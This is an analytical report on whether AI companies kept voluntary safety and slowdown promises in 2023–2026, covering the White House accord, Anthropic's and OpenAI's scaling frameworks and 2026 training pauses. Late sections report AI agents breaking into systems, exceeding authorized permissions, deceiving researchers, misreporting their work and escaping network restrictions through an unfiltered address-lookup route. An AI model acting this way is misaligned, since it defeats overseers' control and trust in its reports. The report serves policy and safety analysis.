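4. Who decides when it ends? A company that can end its own pause will be tempted to do so as soon as the pause becomes expensive, which is when it would matter most. A published condition, such as passing a particular test, makes an early exit easier to notice.
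5. What does a breach cost? The penalty has to exceed what a company gains by making a false promise. Bad publicity may be enough for a company whose customers care about safety, but only if they find out.
6. Are rivals covered? If not, one company's restraint could be real while the industry advances as fast as before.
7. Can effort move elsewhere? Developers may be able to move a training run to another country, keep it just below a legal threshold or shift staff to a kind of research that the rule doesn't cover.

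The first test is close to a definition of real restraint. A promise that clearly fails it is a token gesture however well it does on the others, so the tests shouldn't be added up to give a score. The other six mostly help when nobody can tell what a company would have done otherwise. They also show how long a limit is likely to hold and how much it would slow the whole field.

### Applying the tests to the White House accord

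In the September 29 accord, six companies agreed to internal controls, internal checks on those controls, outside audits and board oversight. The table compares the accord with the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's two most advanced models in June.

| Test | White House accord | Withdrawal of Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Changes what would have happened? | Probably little | Yes, customers lost access |
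| Limits the activity that matters? | It improves oversight but sets no limit on speed | It limited release, not training |
| Who can check? | Auditors whom each company chooses | Anybody who tried to use the models |
| Who decides when it ends? | Each company | The US government |
| Cost of a breach | None stated | Heavy legal penalties |
| Rivals covered? | Six American companies | No, only Anthropic |
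| Can effort move elsewhere? | There is no limit to avoid | Yes, to rivals' models and to Anthropic's next ones |

The accord does badly on the first test because its main demands were not new. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out that draft state and federal rules already included strong internal controls and outside auditors. Anthropic had also promised earlier that month to give outside evaluators access. The accord may have had a larger effect on companies that had made fewer commitments.

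The signatures are also weak evidence of the companies' intentions, because a careless company might sign as readily as a careful one. Anthropic's chief executive had just called for a slowdown, while Musk had founded xAI within months of signing the 2023 pause letter, and both signed. Those who signed got a lunch with the president and perhaps a better chance of avoiding legislation. Audits cost money, but little for companies this large, and each company can influence how demanding its own audit will be.

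The clause on auditors is the accord's weakest point, because everything outsiders learn depends on it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained that it doesn't specify who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both comply even if one commissioned a thorough audit and the other a superficial one. A company could hire the firm that had helped design its safety controls, or limit the audit to areas where it expected to do well. Customers might then mistake a narrow report for approval of the whole model.

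Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, so stricter requirements could bring it business. But King and Lenox found the same problem in the chemical industry, where members also chose their own targets. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission without the same commercial interest, made a broader version of the criticism in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), arguing that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

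The penalty for breaking the accord is mostly bad publicity. A company that falsely claimed to follow it might also be sued for misleading customers or investors, but a plaintiff would have to show that vague promises had a definite meaning. The accord also doesn't cover all rivals, since Microsoft, Amazon and all Chinese developers did not sign it. Within days of the accord, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

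Some of the accord's text could still become useful. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They could use those meetings to define an independent auditor. The board committee is also supposed to make sure the company fixes any problems the audits find. If a board took this seriously, it could hold back a dangerous model until the problem was solved. A published case of a board doing that would be much better evidence of real restraint than the signatures.

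The accord is therefore a token gesture if judged as a slowdown. But neither Trump nor the companies presented it as one, so it is fairer to judge it as a safety measure. *AISN #83*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, describes its contents as voluntary commitments to safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Better monitoring could prevent another break-in like the one at Hugging Face without slowing anyone down.

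### A binding limit that did not last

The withdrawal of Anthropic's models easily passes the first test, because customers lost access for 19 days. But Anthropic had no choice, so the withdrawal isn't evidence of how much the company values safety. Restraint can be real without signaling a company's values, because a government can slow down a company that doesn't care about safety.

However, the withdrawal was a narrow restraint. Export controls cover transfers of technology, so they did not stop Anthropic from training its next models. Customers could also turn to other developers. The withdrawal therefore probably had little effect on the pace of the whole industry.

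The episode also shows that a binding limit may not last. A limit is binding if somebody outside the company can punish a breach, but how long it lasts depends largely on how many people have to agree to remove it. The government could punish Anthropic heavily for breaching the controls, but it could also lift them without asking Congress. Biden's 2023 executive order also created legal duties, and Trump ended them by signing another order. A law is usually harder to remove because repeal normally requires both chambers of Congress and the president, or enough votes to override a veto.

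A voluntary arrangement can last longer than a binding one. British officials have tested frontier models since the institute's early days, although companies can refuse them access. The testing has continued through a change of government and two changes of name, probably because it costs the companies little and gives them useful information. Because it costs them so little, its continuation doesn't show whether a company would accept an expensive delay.

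To judge whether a binding limit will return, people need to see the rules for imposing it. In September 2026, a coalition asked Trump to publish the voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

### Objections to the tests

Intentions are hard to observe, and a company may not have a single intention. Its researchers may want more testing while its investors want sales, and a delay can at once satisfy the researchers, hide a shortage of chips and provide good publicity. CSET's brief warns that some signals are unintentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. The theory of costly signals is also hard to test outside the laboratory. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, notes that a costly signal almost always comes with other signals and circumstances, which makes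 the effect of the cost hard to isolate.

There is good reason to rely more on effects than on motives, because an observer can find out whether customers lost access to a model without knowing why the company withdrew it. Motives matter more for predicting what a company will do after a promise expires or when nobody is checking.

Another objection is that pledges that are easy to make can change behavior even if they reveal nothing at first. King and Lenox describe three ways this could happen: companies can shame those that lag behind, employees can come to accept new standards, and members can learn useful methods from one another. An engineer at Meta could cite the White House accord in an argument with a manager who wanted to skip a test. The chemical industry's record shows that these pressures may be too weak by themselves, but it is only one case, and the study measured emissions,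 not every kind of safety. So an easy pledge deserves little credit when it is announced but could earn more later.

Sacrifices can also be misguided. A company could prove it was serious by delaying a model for a year, yet learn nothing in that time. Somebody who expects AI to cure diseases would count that year as a serious loss and would prefer an accord that leaves the pace of development alone. Passing all seven tests would show that a limit was effective, so people who oppose a slowdown would consider it worse than a token gesture.

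## Have AI companies kept their voluntary safety promises?

The leading AI companies have kept many of their promises to test models and publish information, but they have weakened the promises that could have forced them to stop. They usually changed such a rule before it held them back much, and often gave competition as the reason. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own publications, so it shows more about their policies than their behavior.

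### Scores for the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if something it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers independently scored every company on every question. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

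| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The companies averaged 53% overall. The seven that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69%, and the eight that joined that September averaged 45%. Apple signed ten months later, so it had only five months to publish anything before the cutoff.

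Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, which a thief could use to run a model without the developer's safeguards. The average score was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies are too low to produce that figure.) Some companies may protect their weights well but not disclose how, since the details could help an attacker. But at least one company had disclosed each of the three practices the researchers looked for, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

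Some high scores are less impressive than they look. The average score for marking AI-generated images and sound was 92%, partly because companies that made no models for generating them passed automatically. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum to share information because they all belonged to the same government consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government itself, by agreeing to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

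A high score also doesn't show that the pledge changed anything. OpenAI had hired outside experts to look for dangers in GPT-4 months before it promised the White House to do such testing. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did differently because of a commitment, which none of the 2023 signatories had to do.

### The Seoul commitments and the AI Safety Index

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised to publish their risk thresholds in a safety framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that twenty companies had signed by November 2025 and that eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had still not published one. The signatories also promised to hold back a model that is too risky. That promise is harder to keep than the promise to publish, and harder to check, because counting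 frameworks doesn't show whether a company would hold a model back.

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded the practices of nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and the companies' survey answers, with a cutoff of June 3, 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on the US grade-point scale), followed by OpenAI at 2.28 and Google DeepMind at 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The highest grade was a B- for safety frameworks and a D+ for "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity's survival.

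The institute campaigns for a slowdown, and at least one of the judges, Stuart Russell, signed its 2023 letter, so a company could fairly complain that its critics were grading it. The grades also don't measure whether companies kept their promises. A company that promises nothing can still get an F, and Anthropic came first even though the judges criticized it for retreating from a promise.

The index's judges found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold. This is the index's most useful finding for the slowdown debate, and anyone can check it by comparing old and new versions of the companies' documents.

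### What documents can't show

Public documents can show that a company has a policy and when its wording changed, but not whether staff ran a test properly or an executive overruled them. For example, the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Readers couldn't tell who was right from the company's published framework.

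Sometimes outsiders learn of a lapse only because the company admits it. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of other tests, which could have made a model look less capable than it was. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work, according to the version history on its policy page (2026). Anthropic deserves credit for the admission, since nobody outside the company could have noticed the three-day delay.

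An outside review could find such lapses. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that a reviewer who grades vague commitments as written must rely heavily on interpretation. One alternative is to turn each commitment into specific controls first, as auditors do in finance. Anthropic has promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe.

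### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Because that amount was based on the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, the company could have kept the promise while the team's share of its resources shrank. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, the promised amount would be only about 1% of the total after four years.

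The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the work into other research groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The same month, people familiar with the team told Fortune that it had never received close to the promised 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

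OpenAI did not explain the shortfall. In August 2024 Sam Altman described the pledge as at least 20% for "safety efforts across the entire company", which could include routine work such as filtering offensive content. This broader description made the promise easier to keep and harder to check, and OpenAI did not publish figures that outsiders could use to test either version. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was devoting more computing power to understanding how its models reason and act, but does not give an amount.

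### Google's pledge on weapons

Google's promise about weapons lasted longer than most, and the company seems to have given something up for it, though it was never meant to slow AI development. In 2018 thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used Google's AI to analyze drone footage. That June, Google published a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violated international norms.

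Google let its Maven contract run out. In October 2018 it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications, so it might not have won anyway.

In February 2025 Google removed the list. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, wrote that there was a "global competition" for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. The new principles call for human oversight and for benefits that substantially outweigh foreseeable risks. Google can now weigh each case instead of ruling out a kind of product. People who think democratic armies need good AI see the change as correcting a mistake. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026, according to the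 Future of Life Institute.

### OpenAI's exception for risky rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. The first version, from December 2023, allowed OpenAI to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. Since April 2025, the framework has allowed OpenAI to release models with "High" capabilities if its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Both rules take safeguards into account, so they are more similar than they sound.

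A new clause about competitors was the more important change. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to:

- confirm that the risks had really changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective"

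Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause. Its conditions are stricter than the criticism might suggest, and the public acknowledgment would at least tell outsiders when OpenAI had used the exception. But OpenAI decides whether it has met the conditions. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can reject, although a board committee oversees their decisions.

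In the same document, OpenAI promises that if a model reaches the "Critical" level, at which it could create a new kind of threat, the company will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach that level, because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI had already paused some of its training. A company that didn't take the framework seriously would probably have avoided applying that label to its flagship product shortly before launch.

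However, OpenAI also decided what would end the halt. It had deferred specifying the safeguards for the Critical level, and it was rewriting the framework in August as Astra approached that level. It released Astra on September 23. Five days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI was still working on a framework for documenting these arguments.

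### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the clearest promise to stop of any major developer, and then withdrew most of it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, matched dangerous capabilities with safeguards. Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models became dangerous faster than it could put safeguards in place. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's statement for the British government that year, called this commitment perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the policy.

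| Version | If Anthropic's safeguards are not ready | If rivals are less careful |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | It will pause training or delay release | This is no excuse, except in an extreme emergency |
| May 2025 | It will restrict release and pause training | It "might decide to lower" its safeguards, but must admit the risk and urge the government to regulate |
| February 2026 | It will delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards | It makes no promise to wait unless it has a clear lead |
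| July 2026 | As in February, but it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases | As in February |

The exception for less careful rivals therefore appeared in a footnote at least nine months before it became the basis of the policy. Anthropic made other changes as its models approached the next level of safeguards, known as ASL-3. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the level after that in advance. In May it narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, and put that standard into effect the same month. Anthropic argued that such theft had little bearing on the dangers in question. That may be right, but a company that wanted a standard that was easier to meet would have made the same change.

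Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the February rewrite. It often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone; for example, Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". In its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic added that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, but it conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen".

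Many people who followed Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In Anthropic's defense, it had always reserved the right to revise the policy with its board's approval, and it published each new version with a list of changes. There is no well-documented case of it training a model while its own rules required a pause. But the promise to pause mattered most when keeping it would be expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it before then.

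The 2026 policy is stricter about disclosure. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. For its most capable models, it must also get an outside review if it removes important information from the public version. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company and can publish their criticisms. Outsiders now have a better chance of seeing a danger, but they can no longer be sure that Anthropic will stop if it finds one.

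### Promises that companies kept

Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025, mainly to stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It wasn't certain its models were dangerous enough to require them, but under its policy it had to assume they were unless it could rule that out. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage by any clearly more capable model, and it published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By April it had also met two goals from its new safety roadmap, though one was only to start some security research projects and the other was to finish an internal report.

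Other companies have kept promises too. Twelve Seoul signatories published frameworks, and Google DeepMind (2025) has kept revising its own. In April 2026 it added a new set of capability levels to track. According to the study of the White House commitments, OpenAI and Anthropic had both tested their models for every type of risk on the government's list.

Keeping most of these promises took staff time and money but did not require a company to wait while competitors moved ahead. Anthropic could have faced a delay if its ASL-3 safeguards had not been ready, but it built them at what it called reasonable cost. OpenAI's pauses over Astra are the best evidence so far that a company will follow its own rule when that delays its work.

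### Does a promise made alone become pointless?

The companies argue in their defense that a developer that stops alone makes nobody safer. They say its rivals would build the dangerous model anyway, and the most careful developer would lose the money and influence it could have used to make AI safer. The argument is strongest against a long pause by one company with several close competitors. A promise that a company can't realistically keep may also be worse than none, because the public and legislators may rely on it.

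The strength of the argument depends on the danger. In the footnote to its 2025 policy, Anthropic reasoned that if a rival had already created a serious risk, the extra risk from Anthropic would be small. That makes sense for misuse, because if a terrorist can get help from a rival's unprotected model, another model with somewhat better safeguards adds little danger.

It makes much less sense for accidents. Suppose five companies each have a model with an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe by escaping control. If four proceed, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. If the fifth also proceeds, it rises to 9.6%. The fifth company adds 1.8 percentage points, nearly all of its own model's 2% risk, even though the others were already taking the same risk. The break-in at Hugging Face was this kind of accident, since the agents did something nobody had asked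 them to do.

Because these promises include exceptions for what rivals do, one careless developer could also weaken the rules at both OpenAI and Anthropic. If that developer released a dangerous model, OpenAI could relax its requirements, though it would have to remain more protective than that developer. Anthropic's promise to wait would not apply either, unless it had a clear lead, because not every close rival would have strong safeguards. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether its conditions apply, so even its promise to match careful rivals may rarely take effect.

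The evidence for the defense is mixed. After Google withdrew from the cloud contract, the Pentagon still bought cloud services from its competitors. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of its first policy, though they might have done so anyway. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that such frameworks later served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. So a promise that one company makes alone may still be useful, even if the company later withdraws part of it.

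The defense also covers only some of the promises that companies weakened or neglected. OpenAI could have given its alignment team the promised computing power without stopping any model, although it would have had less for its products. Protecting model weights is useful whatever competitors do, and it keeps them from stealing the company's work.

### What the law can now enforce

California's SB 53 makes some of these promises enforceable. It requires large developers to publish a framework on catastrophic risks and follow it, and it bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about those risks or their compliance with the framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, and the $1 million maximum is small for companies of this size.

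In an early dispute under the law, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied it. They disagreed partly about what the framework meant, so vague wording can protect a company even when the law requires it to keep its promises.

Companies have also separated their legal promises from their voluntary ones. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for legal duties and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. In May 2026 OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to cover SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. It overlaps with the Preparedness Framework, which the company still uses for practices that go beyond the law. A promise to pause is probably much harder to enforce if it appears only in a voluntary document.

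SB 53 also lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could have made its February 2026 revision under that rule. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. The European Commission can go further and require a developer to reduce a serious risk even if the developer never promised to.

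## Did the companies that called for a slowdown in 2026 slow down?

OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed some work in the second half of 2026, mostly by weeks, and neither stopped building more capable models. The evidence for Google, Meta and xAI is much thinner and, if anything, suggests they did not slow down. Release dates and benchmark scores do not yet show that the industry as a whole has slowed.

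### OpenAI's two training pauses

OpenAI slowed down first, a month before Amodei's September essay. On August 7, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was slowing Astra's release because of what the model could do in a cyberattack, perhaps the first time a leading lab had slowed one of its models for that reason.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on August 18, gave two reasons for a wider slowdown: the break-in at Hugging Face, and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's own framework. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned reinforcement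 learning run was still on hold. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Because the pause applied to the later stage, OpenAI could keep pretraining other models.

Anthropic saw no need to follow OpenAI in pausing because it said its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In November, Anthropic announced a delay of its own.

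OpenAI stopped training its latest models again on September 25. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that this came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites over the summer. The Beijing business daily 北京商报 described a more recent cause in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). It reported that on September 20, an agent working on a search task got past its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot outside. The agent did this through the system that looks up web addresses, which OpenAI had not filtered tightly enough. Automatic monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it within three more. OpenAI closed the gap, abandoned that training run and planned a new one. The pause also covered evaluations and internal work in which models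 use tools, while ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running.

The first pause had a stated length, but Condon reported that OpenAI would end the second "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again as other problems emerged. OpenAI later restarted training and internal use after tightening security and cutting off internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The ban on internet access may matter more than the lost days, because it could also make later models slower to train.

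### The canceled GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28 OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, an upgrade to the GPT-6 Astra model it had released that month. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the company had planned to launch the upgrade in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, the upgrade had tried to deceive researchers.

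In *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns* (Ha, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explains that the new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on a difficult task. But it "didn’t quite meet the bar" in staying within what users had authorized or in telling them what kind of work it had done. Jain described a trade-off in which a model that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle is more useful, but also more likely to get around one that somebody put there on purpose. GPT-6.1 Astra also did worse than the version already on sale on OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

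OpenAI said it would soon release other models that met its standard, and it released GPT-6.2 in November. Customers therefore waited about a month longer than planned for a better Astra. If GPT-6.2 was always due in November, they lost only an intermediate version.

### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

Anthropic announced its own steps on November 30, in Amodei's second essay on pacing. The main one was to delay pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January at the earliest. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

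Each of the steps leaves a good deal of work free to continue.

| What Anthropic is holding back | What can continue |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model, until January or later | Research that will go into that model |
| General release of new frontier models, until its misuse classifiers improve | Use inside the company |
| Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones, for 14 days after training | Such research with older models, and safety and security work with the new one |

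Anthropic delayed some launches because it was waiting for better misuse classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests), according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. He reported that dozens of technical employees had already switched from making models more capable to making them safer and more secure, and that over 100 more were following, including several senior leaders of capability work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the company postponed the full internal use of one frontier model, and that the extra time helped it find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its systems.

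In October Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices, the first step of the plan in Amodei's September essay. Within weeks, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. This is an early sign that the evaluators can publish worrying findings, but it isn't a hard test of their independence, because investors can also take it as evidence of how good the models are. A harder test will come when METR wants to publish something that would drive customers away from Anthropic.

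### Amodei's five principles for a law

Most of the second essay concerns a proposed federal law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an issue of his newsletter, summarizes its five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
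3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like that of an employee, as bank supervisors do.
4. A significantly more capable model would have to wait before its developer could use it to improve the next one.
5. Capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not kept up.

If Congress enacted the second, fourth and fifth principles, they would be level 4 on the scale of outcomes, and all three could delay a model's release. They go further than the draft bill that leaked in October, which did not require evaluators to have a license. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and thinks compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed with him on both points.

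Under the fourth principle, Amodei suggests a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. Anthropic has adopted 14 days, about a sixth to a quarter of what its own chief executive considers a suitable starting point. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and a "first small step", and says the period may increase.

The likely delay is even shorter than 14 days, because Anthropic can keep using its previous model for research while it waits. It loses only the extra speed that the new model would have provided. If the new model makes research *k* times as fast as the old one does, then in a wait of *T* days the company completes work that would have taken *T*/*k* days with the new model, so it loses *T*(1 − 1/*k*) days.

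| Research speed with the new model | Days lost in a 14-day wait | Days lost in a 60-day wait | Days lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2.3 | 10 | 15 |
| 2 times as fast | 7 | 30 | 45 |
| 10 times as fast | 12.6 | 54 | 81 |

METR's estimate of a nearly twofold speedup covers all the AI help Anthropic gets, so one new model probably adds much less than that over its predecessor. The first row is probably closest to the present, which suggests that Anthropic now loses two or three days per model by waiting.

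The table also shows an advantage of a waiting period. It slows development only slightly while AI contributes modestly to research, and most when self-improvement is fastest. It also limits how quickly AI generations can follow one another if each has to help build the next. A 14-day wait would still allow about 26 generations a year, which is hardly a limit, while a 60-day wait would allow six and a 90-day wait four.

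In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) calculated that if six more generations of Claude separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, six waits of 14 days would delay it by 84 days. He called this estimate optimistic because the point of no return may be much less than six generations away. The delay would also be shorter if research continued during the waits. He found the offer so inadequate that it "very nearly makes me speechless".

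Letting safety researchers use the new model immediately is sensible, but it creates a gap in the rule. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can count as safety research and also make the model more useful for building its successor. Anthropic decides how to classify such work, unless METR has the access and willingness to disagree.

### Google, Meta and xAI

The heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft endorsed Amodei's September plan within hours, according to Parekh, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented. The endorsements did not commit any of them to a date or a limit.

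Google's behavior since then fits poorly with its support. On November 29, the day before Amodei proposed a speed limit on AI improving AI, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model, Constantin reported. Google was advertising progress from a process whose pace its chief AI executive had recently agreed to limit. A company can support a common limit and still compete until there is one, but a company that does so has not yet given anything up.

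Meta's chief scientist signed the staff statement in July, and Meta and xAI signed the White House accord. Neither document set a limit on the speed of development. If Meta or xAI postponed any training because of the calls, the delay attracted far less attention than those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies sometimes postpone models without telling anyone, so the lack of attention is weak evidence either way.

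### Releases, benchmark scores and spending

If the calls had slowed the industry, new models should eventually come out less often, improve by less or attract less investment.

The pace of OpenAI's releases did not clearly change. GPT-5.6 came out in the summer, GPT-6 in September and GPT-6.2 in November, so the gap between releases was about as long after Amodei's first essay as before it. OpenAI also launched two other GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, in September. Version numbers are a poor measure of progress, though, because a company can call a small improvement a new version or save several large ones for a single release.

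Independent tests measure progress better. The firm Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into a single index. The best score on that index was still rising in late October, when Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon took first place. In November, the firm found that GPT-6.2 Sol had matched the overall score of September's GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task.

This does not prove that the delays failed. Developers had trained, or at least planned, most of the models they released in October and November before the September essay came out. A model that Anthropic starts pretraining in January instead of November will need months of training and testing, so the delay will only show in 2027.

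Even then, the effect of a single delay may be hard to see. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites METR's finding that the length of the software tasks AI can complete by itself doubles about every four months. At that rate, it grows by about 27% in six weeks and eightfold in a year. Releases are irregular enough to hide a six-week delay at one company, especially if its rivals release models in the meantime. A mandatory 90-day wait for every developer would be easier to detect.

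Anthropic's spending plans suggest that it expects to keep growing. Its securities filing of November 2 disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune. A company that thought a long halt was likely would be reluctant to sign such contracts. But the same chips can be used to serve customers or run safety research, so the commitments are compatible with pacing. The figure mainly shows how expensive a long pause would be if Anthropic had to keep paying for its computers.

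### Would the delays have happened anyway?

A delay shows restraint only if the company could have gone ahead. OpenAI's first pause, which lasted two weeks, only partly meets this test. Its agents had just broken into another company's systems, and any developer would then have had to repair its test environments, if only because a second break-in might bring lawsuits and drive customers away. Some of the pause was probably unavoidable. The longer hold on OpenAI's largest run is better evidence that the company gave something up.

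The second pause is more convincing as restraint. OpenAI considered the September escape less serious than earlier incidents, and its monitoring had caught it quickly. The company could have fixed the filter and continued the run. Although the training already penalized such escapes, OpenAI abandoned the run and lost the computing power it had used.

It is harder to judge whether stopping the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra was restraint. Businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its permissions and misreports what it did, so ordinary quality control might have stopped the launch even without calls for a slowdown. Still, OpenAI was competing closely with Anthropic and Google and had a model that was better in some respects, and a less careful company might have released it with a warning.

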